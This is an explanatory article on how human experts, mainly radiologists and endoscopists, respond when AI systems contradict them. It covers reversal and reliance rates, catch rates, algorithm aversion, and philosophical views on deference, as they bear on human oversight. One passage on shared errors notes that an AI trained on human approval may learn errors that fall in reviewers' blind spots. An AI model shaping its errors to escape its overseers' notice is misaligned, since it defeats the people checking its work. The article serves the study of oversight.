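# When AI systems confidently contradict human experts: effects on expert judgment and oversight

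## What does a human checker do when the AI disagrees?

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and decides whether to accept it. Radiologists do this with software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and programmers do it with code that a language model wrote. Many plans for keeping more capable systems safe assume the same kind of checking, including scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check unaided. The overseer catches errors only by rejecting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore studied what people do when a machine's answer differs from their own. They have found that people sometimes abandon their own correct answers and sometimes ignore correct advice.

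Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal, and the software then marks a region of the same image as cancer with a stated confidence of 95%. This is a contradiction, because the AI's answer differs from hers. Exactly one answer is right, since the patient either has cancer or does not. The radiologist can keep her reading or change it, so the case can end in four ways.

| First reading | AI's answer | What she does | Outcome | For the patient |
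|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (no cancer) | Wrong | Keeps her reading | Correct self-reliance | No needless tests |
| Right (no cancer) | Wrong | Switches | Harmful reversal | Needless tests |
| Wrong (cancer missed) | Right | Switches | Beneficial reversal | Cancer found |
| Wrong (cancer missed) | Right | Keeps her reading | Under-reliance | Cancer still missed |

The scheme follows Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* call the harmful reversal "over-reliance" and the beneficial one "correct AI reliance". In their medical example of over-reliance, a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without the AI follows its wrong advice and misses it.

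Two reviewers can fall in the same row for different reasons. One looks again at the marked region, sees a distortion she had overlooked and changes her report because of it. Another changes hers because the software showed 95%. Only the second shows deference, which is adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without settling the matter on the evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, can produce harmful reversals. But a harmful reversal alone does not prove automation bias, since deferring may have been the better choice if the software is usually more accurate on scans of that kind.

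### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on these questions use the judge-advisor system, a set-up from research on human advice that goes back to the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in the 1990s. The "judge", who must make the decision, first answers without advice and rates how likely she thinks her answer is to be right. She then sees the advice, answers again and rates her confidence again. The experimenter knows the correct answer, so every disagreement on a yes-or-no question fits into one row of the table.

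Schemmer and colleagues ran the experiment with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. After this initial judgment, a text classifier gave its verdict, and for half the participants the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was or, after two practice reviews, which answers had been correct.

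The expert's first answer, recorded before she sees the AI's advice, is the main evidence of whether the advice changed her judgment. Suppose a radiologist instead saw the software's mark before looking at the scan, then wrongly reported cancer. Perhaps she would have read the scan as normal, and the mark changed her mind. She might also have made the same mistake alone, or accepted the mark before forming any view, in which case there was no judgment to reverse. Her final report would be the same in all three cases. An experimenter could give a second group the same scans without the software and compare error rates, but this would show only the average effect of the advice, not which individual readings it overturned.

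*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. In twenty, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, and in four they saw the advice from the start (some papers did both). Yet ten of the 22 counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake unaided, which attributes to the AI errors it only failed to correct.

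The design also sacrifices some realism. In ordinary work the AI's output is often on the screen from the start, and a person who has just committed to an answer may defend it harder than one who has not. The design also suits chatbot conversations poorly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over many turns a model can shape how the user frames the question, and there may be no clear point at which the user had an independent answer. Other kinds of oversight fall outside the design altogether. The review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, covers only AI that advises and leaves the decision to a person. It excludes systems that act on their own until a human overrides them, and many overseers of AI agents work with such systems.

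### Putting numbers on it

Where answers are quantities, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 10%, the software puts it at 90% and she settles on 34%, the weight is (34 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Researchers usually set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so someone who moves away from the advice is counted as having ignored it. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct, so 0.30 could be far too low if the patient has cancer or too high if the patient doesn't.

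For yes-or-no answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept a correct first answer after the AI gave wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people changed a wrong first answer after the AI gave the correct one. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The reviewer is initially right in 40 and keeps her answer in 30 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 30/40, or 75%. The ten correct answers she abandons are harmful reversals. The AI is right in the other 60. She switches to its answer in 24 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 24/60, or 40%, and the remaining 36 are cases of under-reliance. Overall, her correct answers rise from 40 to 54. A study that reported only accuracy would show this gain of 14 but not the ten harmful reversals.

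*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the same two rates to advice from language models, and also divided the rate at which people switch to correct advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. For the reviewer above, this ratio is 40% over 25%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that she is just as likely to switch when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

In the hotel-review study, participants who saw no highlighted words kept 71.87% of their correct first answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and took correct advice in only 29.59% of the cases where they had been wrong. They therefore switched about 28% of the time when the AI was wrong and about 30% of the time when it was right, a ratio of roughly 1.05. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.87% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was bad, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to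 change answers. The task was hard enough to explain this reluctance, since people working alone got 55.5% right and guessing would give 50%. With highlighted words, participants took correct advice 38.87% of the time and kept nearly the same share of their correct first answers, which raised the ratio to about 1.27. Even then, people with the AI did not do significantly better than people alone.

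An aid can also improve one rate while worsening the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 people, explanations shown alongside the AI's confidence scores helped participants keep their own correct answers but made them less willing to accept correct advice. The first result alone would make the explanations look purely helpful.

Safety plans depend most directly on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the human reviewer stops. It is usually lower than relative self-reliance because it also counts errors that the reviewer would have made herself. If the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake in another 20 cases beyond the 100 disagreements, the AI would have made 60 errors in total and the reviewer would have stopped 30, giving a catch rate of 50% against a self-reliance of 75%. A reviewer who gives in to the AI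 needs support in holding her view, while one who makes the same mistakes as the AI needs more skill or better evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a roughly comparable figure. Its participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so around six in ten errors got through either way.

### Three things "erosion" can mean

When people say AI erodes expert judgment, they may mean that experts change their answers, lose confidence or put in less effort. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The reversal rates above count changed answers.

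A checker can become less confident in an answer without changing it. The radiologist may still sign "normal" as she planned, but at 60% sure instead of 90%. The self-reliance measure would show no change, but she may order an extra test or defer to the software more easily on the next scan. Whether the drop is a loss depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If she is right on six in ten of the scans where this software contradicts her, she should be 60% sure.

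Third, she may put less effort into checking. This is the hardest change to detect, because when the AI is right, a careless check and a careful one lead to the same report. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording how people reach an answer, such as whether they open the sources or ask follow-up questions. They add that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine. She may also check less carefully when the AI agrees with her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. The two reliance rates would miss this because they exclude cases of agreement.

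People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

Long before chatbots, psychologists had found that people give advice too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move their estimates 30–35% of the way toward the adviser's. Someone who wants to be accurate and knows nothing special about the adviser should generally move halfway, because averaging two independent guesses cancels part of the error in each. Explanations for the shortfall include egocentrism and overconfidence.

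People can be reluctant to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) call this algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus. The model was clearly better, but people who had watched it perform, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model beat the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. People lost confidence in the model after its mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence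 in the human forecaster after larger ones.

Logg and colleagues found something like the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Participants who believed the advice came from other people moved, on average, 30% of the way from their own guess toward it. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way. Even 45% is low for advice that was the average of 415 guesses, so people can prefer advice from an algorithm and still give it too little weight.

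The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distaste for algorithms, when its participants mostly preferred the model until they had seen it fail. The tasks also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for one all-or-nothing choice covering future forecasts, whereas Logg and colleagues measured how far people revised a single estimate, and found a weaker effect when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. An overseer contradicted by an AI is like Dietvorst's participants in that her own answer is at stake, but she may never receive the feedback that put them off the model. Newer work has not found a consistent preference either. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm as decision-maker.

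The last experiment by Logg and colleagues is more relevant to expert overseers because it compared lay people with national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), drawing partly on that experiment, describes aversion to algorithms as often stronger among domain experts. However, the evidence on experts is limited, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay users or crowd workers.

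## When should an expert accept the AI's answer over their own?

Whether a reviewer should accept the answer of an AI that contradicts her depends first on how often each of them is wrong, and then on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases and how much harm each kind of error does. A small numerical example shows why the policy that produces the most correct answers can leave nobody checking the AI.

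### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist and a software program check the same 1,000 scans for cancer. She is right on 90% and the software on 95%. Assume their errors are independent, so the software is wrong on 5% of the scans she gets right and 5% of those she gets wrong. She makes 100 errors, the software makes 50, and both are wrong on five scans. She and the software agree on those five, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

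That leaves 95 scans where only she is wrong and 45 where only the software is wrong. They disagree on these 140 scans, or 14% of the total, and the software is right in about 68% of them. So when the software contradicts her, her confidence in her own answer should drop from 90% to about 32%, unless she knows something more about this particular scan.

If she always accepts the software's answer, her final answers contain the same 50 errors in 1,000 as the software's. Her catch rate is zero, and the hospital would get the same results without her. If she always keeps her own answer, she stops 45 of the software's 50 errors, a catch rate of 90%, but she misses the other 5 and rejects 95 correct answers, for a total of 100 errors. Switching on a random half of the disagreements would only put her midway between these results, with 75 errors and a catch rate of 45%.

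So a hospital that counted correct diagnoses would want her to give way, and one that employed her to stop the AI's errors would want her to hold firm. Which is better depends on the costs. On the 140 disagreements, holding firm produces 95 human errors and giving way lets through 45 AI errors, so she should hold firm when

cost of an AI error / cost of a human error > 0.095 / 0.045 ≈ 2.1

A programmer who thinks a coding agent's change opens a security hole should reject it, even though she will usually be wrong. Rejecting a good change may lose her an afternoon, while approving a security hole may expose every customer's data. When software marks a possible cancer that the radiologist didn't see, accepting its answer can be the safer choice, because a missed cancer may be far worse than needless tests.

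### Shared errors and confidence

The radiologist and the AI are unlikely to err independently, since a faint tumor in dense tissue is hard for both to detect. The table keeps her accuracy at 90% and the AI's at 95%, and changes only how many of the AI's 50 errors she also makes.

| AI errors she would also make | Disagreements per 1,000 | AI right when they disagree | Catch rate if she always holds firm | Hold firm if an AI error costs more than |
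|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent) | 140 | 68% | 90% | 2.1 human errors |
| 30 | 90 | 78% | 40% | 3.5 human errors |
| 50 (all of them) | 50 | 100% | 0% | No ratio is high enough |

In the bottom row, the AI is right in every disagreement with her but still wrong on one scan in 20. Its errors might fall in her blind spots by chance, or because developers trained it on human approval, which rewards errors that reviewers don't notice. To find these errors, someone would have to check the cases where she and the AI agree, because none of them appear in the disagreements.

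She can do better by using her confidence, because so far she has treated all her readings as equally reliable. Suppose instead that she is 99% sure on half the scans and 81% sure on the other half, and that she is right at those rates. She keeps her own answer on the first half, where she is more accurate than the software, and accepts the software's answer on the second. This leaves about 30 errors per 1,000 scans, fewer than she or the software would make alone, and she still prevents about half of the software's errors.

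This works only if her confidence is calibrated. If she were right on 90% of the scans in both halves, the same policy would give 75 errors, and she would have done better to defer to the AI every time. The AI's stated confidence matters too. When both parties are calibrated, their errors are independent, and all errors are equally harmful, the better answer is the one held with more confidence. But if the AI displayed 99.5% confidence on every scan while being right on only 95%, following this rule would make her defer every time, and she would again catch none of its errors.

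### Who was right in real disagreements

Few studies report who was right when doctors and an AI disagreed, and their results differ widely. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, first unaided and then, after a month's break, with AI software. Half the women had cancer, confirmed by biopsy. The other half had a benign biopsy or went two years without a cancer diagnosis. When the AI and the consultants disagreed, the AI was right in 174 of 319 readings (55%). It was right in 63% of disagreements with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents.

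These seem to be disagreements that remained after the radiologists had seen the AI's output. The AI read the same 500 cases for all three groups, so its error totals should be the same in each. Combining the counts with the accuracy figures for the AI-assisted round gives 51 missed cancers and 23 false alarms in every group, while using the unaided figures gives a different total for each. If so, the 55% leaves out every case in which a consultant switched to the AI's answer, and consultants who kept their own were wrong slightly more often than right. The same arithmetic gives a catch rate of about 49% for consultants and 42% for junior residents, but it can't separate the errors they accepted from the AI from those they would have made anyway.

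The direction of the disagreement mattered even more than seniority. The AI was right 67% of the time when it flagged a cancer and the consultant didn't, but only 20% of the time when the consultant flagged one and the AI didn't. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of cases. If one woman in 100 had cancer instead of one in two, and error rates stayed the same, the AI would be right in only about 19% of disagreements, because most would be its false alarms. A consultant might still want to look again at every alarm because of the harm a missed cancer can do.

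The radiologists did far better in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared seven radiologists with a commercial tool on 336 images. The radiologists were right in 76 of 86 disagreements (88%). The developer had not trained the tool specifically on fragile bones, which can look unusual after repeated fractures, and the tool missed many fractures that the radiologists found. Working alone, the tool judged 74.8% of examinations correctly, compared with 83.4% for the average radiologist.

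But Pauling and colleagues counted a disagreement only when at least five of the seven radiologists opposed the AI, so the 88% doesn't apply to a single radiologist who disagrees with it. Large majorities are right much more often than individuals. If seven radiologists were each right 76% of the time and erred independently, at least five would be right in 78% of cases and at least five would be wrong in only 1%. Real radiologists share some errors, so requiring a large majority helps them less than this, but it still helps. Two other pediatric radiologists set the correct answers by consensus, with access to clinical information and earlier images that neither the seven radiologists nor the AI had.

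The most lopsided result comes from a Boston hospital. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A senior radiologist reviewed these and sided with the original report in all but two. This does not establish that radiologists who disagree with the tool are right 99.6% of the time, because the reviewer saw both the report and the AI's output, and no biopsy or follow-up scan confirmed who was right. Many discrepancies also concerned a nodule's size or location, and only 180 of the 546 were disagreements over detecting a nodule large enough to affect care. The radiologists had written their reports with the AI's output available, so, as in Singapore, any AI suggestion they had accepted did not count as a disagreement.

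*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists at a Budapest hospital with an AI of similar accuracy. Radiologists working without the AI found 71 fractures that it missed and missed 63 that it found. After the hospital made the tool available for optional use, radiologists found 37 that the AI missed and missed 57 that it found. The AI was also more accurate on the second set of images, so the change doesn't show that the radiologists had become worse at resisting or using it.

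The Budapest figures imply that only five of 621 fractures in the first period were missed by both the radiologists and the AI, fewer than if their errors were independent. But the method probably undercounts shared errors. One musculoskeletal radiologist set the correct answers by reading the same kind of image, and an expert then re-examined the discrepancies. That radiologist could also miss a fracture that doesn't show clearly on an X-ray, and the study would then count it as no fracture.

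When the answers are yes or no, whichever of the expert and the AI is more accurate on a set of cases is also right in more of their disagreements. The share of disagreements an AI got right at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with another tool, another group of patients or a less experienced reader. A reviewer deciding whether to trust an AI would need its record on cases like hers. That record would need to count the cases where the AI said yes and the expert said no separately from the reverse, and to check the answers against something other than a colleague's opinion.

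### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this choice. On the preemption view, which Joseph Raz developed for political authority and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief, a person who recognizes a more reliable source should let its verdict replace her own reasons. She still remembers them but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering how late she is. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with everything else she knows.

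*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) discusses the main argument for preemption, which concerns track records. Suppose someone gives an authority's verdicts extra weight but doesn't always follow them. She is wrong as often as the authority when she follows it, but when she contradicts it she is still wrong as often as before, which is more. Raz concludes that she can match its record only by following it every time. The worked example supports this as long as the radiologist can't tell which disagreements the software has right. If she switched on a random 68% of the disagreements, to match the software's odds, she would be right on only 56% of them, against 68% if she always switched. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people make this mistake. When a green light flashes 75% of the time, they predict green on about 75% of trials, while rats always choose green and are right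 more often.

Lackey has several objections. Someone could follow an authority every time because its word outweighs their other reasons, without setting those reasons aside, and be right just as often as someone who did set them aside. They could do better still by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong. They also need their own reasons to recognize an absurd verdict. In Zagzebski's example, a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and Zagzebski accepts that this can defeat the patient's belief that the physician is an authority. Lackey argues that the patient can see the absurdity only by weighing the advice against what she already knows.

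A defender of preemption can reply that the exception helps only if the person can reliably spot the authority's mistakes, and that if she can, it was never an authority for her on those cases. The radiologist with calibrated confidence is an example, because the software is more accurate overall but she is more accurate on the half of the scans where she is 99% sure. So the dispute is partly about whether to judge authority over a whole field or case by case. A reviewer usually knows only the AI's overall accuracy, and without feedback she may not know how accurate she is when she feels sure.

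Preemption would make a human overseer largely superfluous, because she would have to adopt the AI's verdict. Lackey notes that the same would be true of jurors if expert witnesses were authorities in this sense. The total evidence view lets the overseer weigh the AI's verdict alongside her own evidence, and it also applies to sources less reliable than she is. In the fragile-bone study, radiologists who saw the weaker AI's output raised their accuracy from 83.4% to 90.7% of examinations, though some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone read the images unaided first.

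Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate directly to AI and argues that preemption is riskier with a machine than with a human expert. A human adviser may hesitate or give an incoherent reason, which warns the listener that something is wrong, while many AI systems give no such sign. Users may also assume that a system with a strong record has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

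- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The fragile-bone images illustrate the first situation, and a radiologist who has seen the patient's earlier scans may be in the fourth. The third is harder to apply to an overseer. If she counts as comparably reliable, her own disagreement is enough to suspend deference every time. If she doesn't, she has no grounds for holding firm when she has looked at the same image and simply judged it differently, and the AI's ordinary errors go uncorrected. Lange presents the account as a reason to keep humans in control, because someone must notice when one of the four situations arises, but that is a narrower job than catching errors in general. He thinks few current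 systems meet the standard for default deference, though some well-validated medical imaging tools come close.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, and it opposes the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Even if the paper is correct, a radiologist who denies that the software is an expert still faces a 68% chance that it is right and she is wrong.

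Distinguishing what an expert believes from what she reports is more useful to an overseer. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén considers a doctor asked for a second opinion. She may suspect, all things considered, that the first doctor is right, but her job is to set that diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results alone suggest to her. Dellsén calls this "expert acceptance" and separates it from belief. Similarly, the radiologist could think the software is probably right and still record that she reads the scan as normal.

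Dellsén accepts that this independence doesn't make any single expert more reliable. It helps people who rely on several experts, because their agreement is then stronger evidence that they are right. His general proof is open to challenge because it assumes that less independent experts are no more likely to agree on a truth, so that all their extra agreement is on falsehoods. The worked example doesn't depend on that assumption. When the radiologist answers independently and agrees with the software, their shared answer is right 99.4% of the time (855 of 860 scans). If she always defers to the software, they agree on every scan and the shared answer is right only 95% of the time.

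The radiologist's independent answer is most useful when someone else settles her disagreements with the software. Suppose the hospital sends the 140 disputed scans to a second radiologist who is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the others'. Final accuracy rises to 98.1%, and the hospital stops 81% of the software's errors, so it no longer has to choose between accuracy and the catch rate. This requires 140 extra readings per 1,000 scans, and the gain shrinks if the second radiologist tends to make the same errors as the first or defers to the software. If nobody else looks at the case, the first radiologist's report is also the final decision, and she again has to weigh the 68% chance that the software is right against the harm each kind of error would do.

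## How often do doctors drop a correct diagnosis because an AI disagrees?

In the two medical studies with enough detail to calculate a rate, doctors dropped about three in ten of their correct diagnoses when an AI wrongly contradicted them. Other experiments have produced more alarming figures, but most of them did not record a first diagnosis before showing the AI's answer, so they could not count reversals.

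### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, a purported AI system suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
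|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist got two or three right and the average very experienced one got five or six. The gap between inexperienced radiologists' scores with correct suggestions (80%) and wrong ones (20%) doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions hurt, because the two sets contained different mammograms and nobody read either set without the AI. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 55% of both sets correctly on her own, the correct suggestions raised her score by about 25 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 35, which is still serious. The suggestion was also on the screen from the start, so Dratsch and colleagues could not observe anyone abandoning a correct answer.

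Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan came closer to answering this in a 2026 experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, then with recommendations plus heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The radiologists saw some recommendations before making their own decision and others only after recording a first reading.

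When doctors saw the AI's recommendation before making their own reading, they followed the altered, wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterward, they made harmful reversals, changing a correct first reading toward the wrong advice, in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

The total of 180 seems to include every altered case shown in that order, even those where the radiologist's first reading was wrong and there was no correct answer to drop. Thirty percent of 200 mammograms is 60, half of 60 is 30, and six radiologists reading 30 each makes 180. Radiologists working alone were right on 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If they did equally well on the altered ones, the 61 reversals came from about 155 correct first readings, and the true rate was about 39%.

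The count for recommendations shown first has the opposite problem, because it probably includes errors that the radiologists would have made unaided. Committing to a reading before seeing the AI's therefore made little difference, four cases at most. Pesapane's experiment gives weak evidence that this protects radiologists from being drawn toward someone else's answer, though he calls it "the cheapest available protection" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

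Heatmaps seemed to help much more. With them, the radiologists followed altered advice in 32 of 180 cases when it came first and 31 of 180 when it came second, about half as often as before. But the heatmap round came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice. The raw counts also imply that heatmaps reduced the odds of a biased decision by about 60% in both cases, but the researchers' statistical adjustments lowered those estimates to 44% and 39%.

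The way the errors were created may also have made them easier to notice. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original analysis, they would sometimes have clashed with the altered recommendation and given the radiologist a clue that it was wrong. When a model makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap and recommendation come from the same faulty analysis. The purported AI in the Dratsch experiment also displayed heatmaps, as AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* shows, but its users still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

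### Counting reversals

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) provides the counts needed to calculate a proper reversal rate. In the study, 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The counts cover 1,034 pairs of readings, each with one reading made without the AI and one made with it. In 20 pairs, the endoscopist was right without the AI and wrong after seeing its incorrect output. The reversal rate depends on which pairs are included in the denominator.

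| The 20 harmful reversals as a share of | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of readings | 1,034 | 1.9% |
| Pairs in which the first reading was correct | 710 | 2.8% |
| Pairs in which the diagnosis changed | 122 | 16.4% |
| Pairs in which the AI contradicted a correct first reading | 70 | 28.6% |

Only the last row shows what doctors do when an AI wrongly contradicts them. The figures in the other rows also depend on how often that happens. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (4.4%) became incorrect for any reason. The paper's abstract gives this share as 9%, but the counts show that 9% is 11 of the 122 changes, and the AI had been right in those 11 cases.

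Some of the 20 reversals might have happened without the AI, since people don't always give the same answer twice. When the AI agreed with endoscopists' first readings, they still changed them in 16 of 724 cases (2.2%). On the videos that the AI got wrong, which may have been harder, they changed readings the AI agreed with in 5 of 84 cases (6%). Both rates are far below 28.6%, so the AI's output probably caused most of the reversals.

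Relying too little on the AI was the larger problem. The AI correctly contradicted a wrong first reading 240 times, and the endoscopists switched in only 86 of these cases (35.8%). They were only about 1.25 times as likely to switch when the AI was right as when it was wrong. In interviews, their only reason for rejecting its output was often that it "did not feel right". Their accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.5%, while the AI alone was right in 85.1% of the same cases.

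Roser and colleagues estimate that endoscopists would have got about 16% more cases right if they had blindly trusted the AI. That estimate leaves out the 55 cases in which the endoscopists ended up right and the AI was wrong. Subtracting those cases gives a net gain of 10.6 percentage points. That would still have been a large improvement in accuracy, but the endoscopists would have caught none of the AI's errors, instead of 36% of them.

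In a study of ear disease, doctors were much better at telling good corrections from bad ones. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 images of eardrums to three professors of ear medicine and ten residents (doctors in specialist training). The doctors diagnosed each image as one of two diseases or neither, first alone and again three months later with a prediction from an AI that was right on 95 of the 100 images. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and in 395 of these (79.2%) they gave the AI's answer the second time. Overall, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

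Only 13 of the 46 dropped correct diagnoses followed a contradiction by the AI. In the other 33, the AI agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis, but the clinician still gave a different one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation between readings. Blaming the AI for all 46 would overstate its harm more than threefold.

The 13 dropped diagnoses are few compared with the 384 corrections partly because an AI this accurate seldom contradicted a correct diagnosis. Clinicians rejected the AI's answer and finished with the right diagnosis in 33 cases. At most five of these began as errors, because 379 of the 384 corrections came from accepting the AI's answer. So when the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, clinicians kept it in 28 to 33 cases and dropped it in 13, or 28–32% of the time. This is close to the rate in the Barrett's esophagus study.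 But by similar arithmetic, these clinicians accepted about 85% of the AI's correct contradictions, compared with 36% in the Barrett's study.

The clinicians in the study by Yi and colleagues had more to gain from accepting the AI's answers. Without the AI, junior residents were right 54.4% of the time and professors 78.7%. The images may also have been unusually clear, because the study kept only those on which two specialists agreed. Everyone read the images first without the AI and then with it three months later, so some of the 384 corrections could reflect further training in between.

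In both studies the two readings were separate, so clinicians may have forgotten their first answer by the time they saw the AI's, which could have made the first one easier to abandon. We also can't tell from the counts why they switched.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they changed a BI-RADS category after seeing the AI's output. They were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, to say that they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or to give another or unclear reason. Only the second reason clearly shows deference to the AI.

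*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much lower figure in pathology. When 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, wrong AI advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of 7%. This figure is comparable with three in ten only if both have the same denominator, as the Barrett's table shows. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more damaging, because the experts' estimates moved further toward the AI's.

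### When the software marks nothing

Software can also contradict a radiologist by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% when using the tool.

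This is better evidence of harm than the Dratsch result because the errors were a real product's own and the same people had read the same images unaided. But the missing marks may not explain the whole fall. The set also contained 14 healthy women for whom the AI had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 21% of them when working alone and 39% with the AI. So they called back fewer of these women in the second round, even though the AI had marked something suspicious. A general reluctance to call women back could account for some of the cancers that readers caught alone but missed with the AI.

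The AI's scores may have contributed to that reluctance. The tool marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried about the region. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

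*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift when radiologists read mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. With AI information, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and may have made the radiologists less willing to call women back.

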